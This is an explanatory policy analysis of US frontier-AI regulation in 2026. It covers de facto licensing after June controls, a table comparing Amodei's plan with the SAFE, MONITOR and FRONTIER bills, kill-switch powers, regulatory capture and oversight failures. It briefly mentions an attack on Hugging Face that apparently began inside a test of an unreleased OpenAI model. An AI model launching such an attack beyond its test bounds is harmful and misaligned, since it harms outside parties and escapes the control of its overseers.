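Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve.

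According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. In October, Lawfare also described the result as licensing in practice, which is fair because after June, any developer that declined a voluntary review had to consider that the government might block its model another way. Customers faced the delays of a licensing system without its main benefit, which is knowing the rules.

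In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

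So far, the American government has been less predictable than the companies it supervises. The June controls took away models already on sale, while OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra did not. This unpredictability comes more from the lack of a law than from anything inherent in government. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's suggestion to treat AI models like aircraft, which must pass technical inspections. A manufacturer can't be sure a new aircraft will pass, but it knows the tests in advance, and airlines can keep flying their existing planes in the meantime.

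### Four proposals for a law

Amodei set out the latest version of his plan on 30 November. By early December, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds for stopping a model | Timing |
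|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | The government, after tests by its agencies or licensed outsiders | The model is unsafe, or its abilities have passed set limits without matching safeguards | A wait of 60–90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successors |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators inside companies | The model fails federal safety standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
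| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, relying on independent verifiers | The developer lacks the required approval | No release before approval |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, relying on independent verifiers | "Imminent catastrophic risk" in the July version, with no binding federal safety standards in the revised one | Verifiers must report such a risk within 72 hours in the July version |

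The proposals differ most when officials do nothing, because MONITOR then keeps the model off the market while FRONTIER lets the company release it. An overworked regulator would therefore delay safe products under MONITOR and miss dangerous ones under FRONTIER. Customers could plan around MONITOR more easily if the regulator had a firm deadline, since every launch would go through the same process. FRONTIER would not interfere with most launches, but an emergency order could come as suddenly as the one in June.

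SAFE and Amodei's plan both cover systems that a company has never released. SAFE's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and the regulator could limit how fast the models' abilities grew. Amodei would require risk assessments before training. The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems offered to customers and incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. That attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

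Companies would need some way to appeal. The SAFE AI Act would include due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under any of the proposals, unless Congress provided otherwise, a company could ask a federal court to overturn an order that was unlawful or had no reasonable basis. Anthropic largely lacked this option in June because Congress exempted export control decisions from such review in 2018. Court review also works better against a long ban than a short delay, which might end before the court ruled. A useful law would give the company a hearing within days and keep the model on hold until then.

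None of this will become law easily. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). To override a veto by Trump, they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). SAFE, the strictest of the three bills, has one Republican sponsor.

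### Who would control the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei wrote at length about making AI behave but didn't discuss the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that if only large companies could afford to comply with the rules, they would be able to write those rules and keep newcomers out, Freedom Bunker reported.

Economists call this regulatory capture, and there is some evidence that the industry is trying it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Amodei's November plan is stricter, but the draft shows why lawmakers shouldn't let any developer write the bill.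 Strine would also require a supermajority of shareholders to approve a company's plan for political spending.

A captured regulator can still be useful. All three bills would let states keep stronger laws, so a company would have to win over many governments to escape strict rules altogether. The plans also apply mainly to the largest developers. Anthropic's June proposal, for example, exempted any company with less than $500 million in AI revenue unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

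Political misuse is a more immediate danger. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to cut off a company's revenue can demand concessions, which might start with safety and later extend to what a model may say. A federal judge has already found that the Defense Department retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk.

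The June controls came three months after that designation. The two may have been unrelated, but without a published standard, Anthropic's customers couldn't tell. A law could reduce such suspicion by listing the permitted grounds for blocking a model and requiring written reasons. It could also give the decision to a commission whose members the president can't easily dismiss, although the Supreme Court has been weakening such protections. All three bills instead put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls and whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure.

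Governments can also be too slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 bills had reached a full House vote. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the package with Lori Trahan, called the process "frustratingly slow". If SAFE became law in January 2027, most of its measures would start in mid-2028. By then, developers will probably have released several more generations of models. That makes SAFE's early emergency power important, but the Secretary would have to use it before the new evaluators and standards were in place, much as officials acted in June.

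An outside regulator would also need time to build expertise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the government must do the first safety checks itself because no independent private market for them exists yet. The obvious people to hire work at AI companies or at small nonprofits such as METR. Tech Policy Press notes that METR relies on the companies for access and free computing. A regulator could pay for its own computers and testers, but it would still compete for staff with companies that can offer shares worth millions.

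### What outsiders need from insiders

An outside authority can act only on what it knows. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July version of FRONTIER would let verifiers see a developer's unredacted records at any time, and the 72 hours would begin once they decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier with full access might have noticed the attack on Hugging Face sooner than OpenAI did, but only if it had asked the right questions about tests that OpenAI's staff had allowed to continue.

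Required reports can also mislead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that a company could technically comply with a rule on risk assessments while hiding what mattered. He notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, already keeps one safety document to comply with SB 53 and another to guide its real decisions.

Aviation offers a model for outside oversight but also shows how it can fail. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software involved. The regulator had the legal power to ground the plane before the first crash, but it did not understand the danger.

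Embedded evaluators would help, and so would employees who can report a danger without losing their jobs. Strine is mainly concerned with outside rules, but he also wants boards to encourage staff to raise concerns, because staff know how the technology affects people. A law could require OpenAI's safety committee, or the directors chosen by Anthropic's trustees, to tell the regulator whenever management overrode a safety objection. The regulator would then know which decisions to examine, and the overseers would have another option in a dispute besides a vote to dismiss the chief executive.
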